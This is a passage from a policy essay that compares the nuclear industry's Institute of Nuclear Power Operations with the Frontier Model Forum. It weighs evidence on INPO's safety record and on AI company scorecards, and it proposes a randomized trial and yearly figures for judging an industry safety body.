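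INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case established INPO's authority, but that took more than three years and a regulator's help.

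INPO describes its work in its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff including those on loan, and an operating budget of about $110 million. That budget is some 37 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 income. INPO now monitors plants continuously and concentrates on the weaker ones. If a member refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, either publicly or with legislators, because that could undermine its credibility.

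### How much credit INPO deserves

The nuclear industry's record has improved a great deal. The oil spill commission reported fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. INPO says that by the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. But it also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and that its plan to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

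These figures measure results, and the Forum has none like them. But they can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility has belonged to it continuously, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about other industries in which nearly all firms joined a programme at the same time.

INPO was one of several causes of the improvement in plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO, the utilities' own safety culture, and a strong, independent regulator. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit. The regulator, the NRC, also did its own work throughout. In 1991 GAO, the audit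 agency of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections.

Some evidence does suggest that INPO itself made a difference. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The Peach Bottom case is more persuasive in one way, because it connects particular warnings to a particular change in management. However, critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and have asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check these criticisms because INPO keeps its grades confidential.

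Better evidence on whether INPO works may be coming. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules written for large conventional plants. If some start-ups join and others don't, researchers will finally have a comparison group, though the start-ups' designs will differ and the more careful ones may be more likely to join. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. If performance holds up despite fewer inspections, there will be a stronger case that INPO deserves some of the credit.

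King and Lenox attribute INPO's success to conditions that Responsible Care lacked: fewer companies, less competition between them, and a regulator that could punish cheating. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely. No insurer requires them to join the Forum, and no agency backs the Forum's guidance the way the NRC backs INPO.

### Scores for AI companies

Several groups now score AI companies, but these scores don't directly measure the Forum's work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the White House, using only information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that category.

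A zero here means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point, though it might still have had excellent security that it chose not to describe. The study therefore measures visible conduct. It also can't separate the Forum's influence from that of the promises, because all six current members made them in the month the Forum launched.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their models, including training data, energy use, safety tests and effects on the economy. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though many of the questions had also changed.

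The index scored every Forum member except Microsoft, and all five finished in the middle. Three companies outside the Forum (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78, and three others (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 15. Whether membership appears to help or harm therefore depends on which outside companies are used for comparison. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent. The best performers sell mainly to other businesses, which may matter more than Forum membership.

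Changes in scores over time do not make the effect of membership any clearer. Amazon and Meta both joined the Forum in May 2024, the month the previous index appeared. By the next edition, Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points and Meta's by 29. Membership alone cannot explain such different results. The Forum's founders have no scores from before they were members, because the first index came out in October 2023, three months after they set up the Forum.

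The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more directly about safety, since its reviewers grade companies' safety practices, including how they assess risks and govern themselves. The July 2026 edition found similar gaps in the safety frameworks of four Forum members and of xAI, which isn't a member. This suggests that membership doesn't guarantee a rigorous framework, but the members' frameworks might have been worse without the Forum. Expert grades also depend on judgement, and reviewers who see only public documents may reward a company for writing well about safety.

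All three projects assess what companies say and do, but none measures the harm caused by the companies' models. The Forum's founders were among the richest and most closely watched developers before it existed, and new laws have since pushed both members and outsiders to publish more. With six members, statistical adjustment can't remove all of these differences.

The Forum could produce better evidence. Suppose twelve outside developers asked for a new set of safety tests. The Forum could choose six at random to get the tests immediately and give them to the other six after six months. Just before the second group received the tests, an independent laboratory would attack all twelve companies' models. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between their results would probably be due to the tests. Twelve companies are too few to detect a small effect. The Forum shouldn't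 delay urgent warnings for an experiment, but it could try this with routine tools.

### Figures worth publishing

An industry body could let outsiders judge it by publishing a few figures each year:

- **Warnings:** how many members sent in the year, by type, and how many members sent at least one.
- **New information:** the share of warnings that told at least one recipient about a flaw it didn't already know.
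- **Speed:** the median time from discovery to warning and from warning to repair, with the number of serious flaws still open after 30 days.
- **Lasting repairs:** the share of past jailbreaks that still work on members' current models when an outside laboratory tries them.
- **Compliance:** how many members met each agreed norm on a fixed date, according to an external auditor, and what happened to those that didn't.
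- **Incidents and near misses:** the number per billion requests, under a definition that stays the same from year to year, with figures for comparable developers outside the body where they exist.

The body should choose these figures before it knows the results and keep publishing them in bad years. An outside auditor should check a sample of the records, because a member could make its repair time look shorter by recording each discovery a week late.
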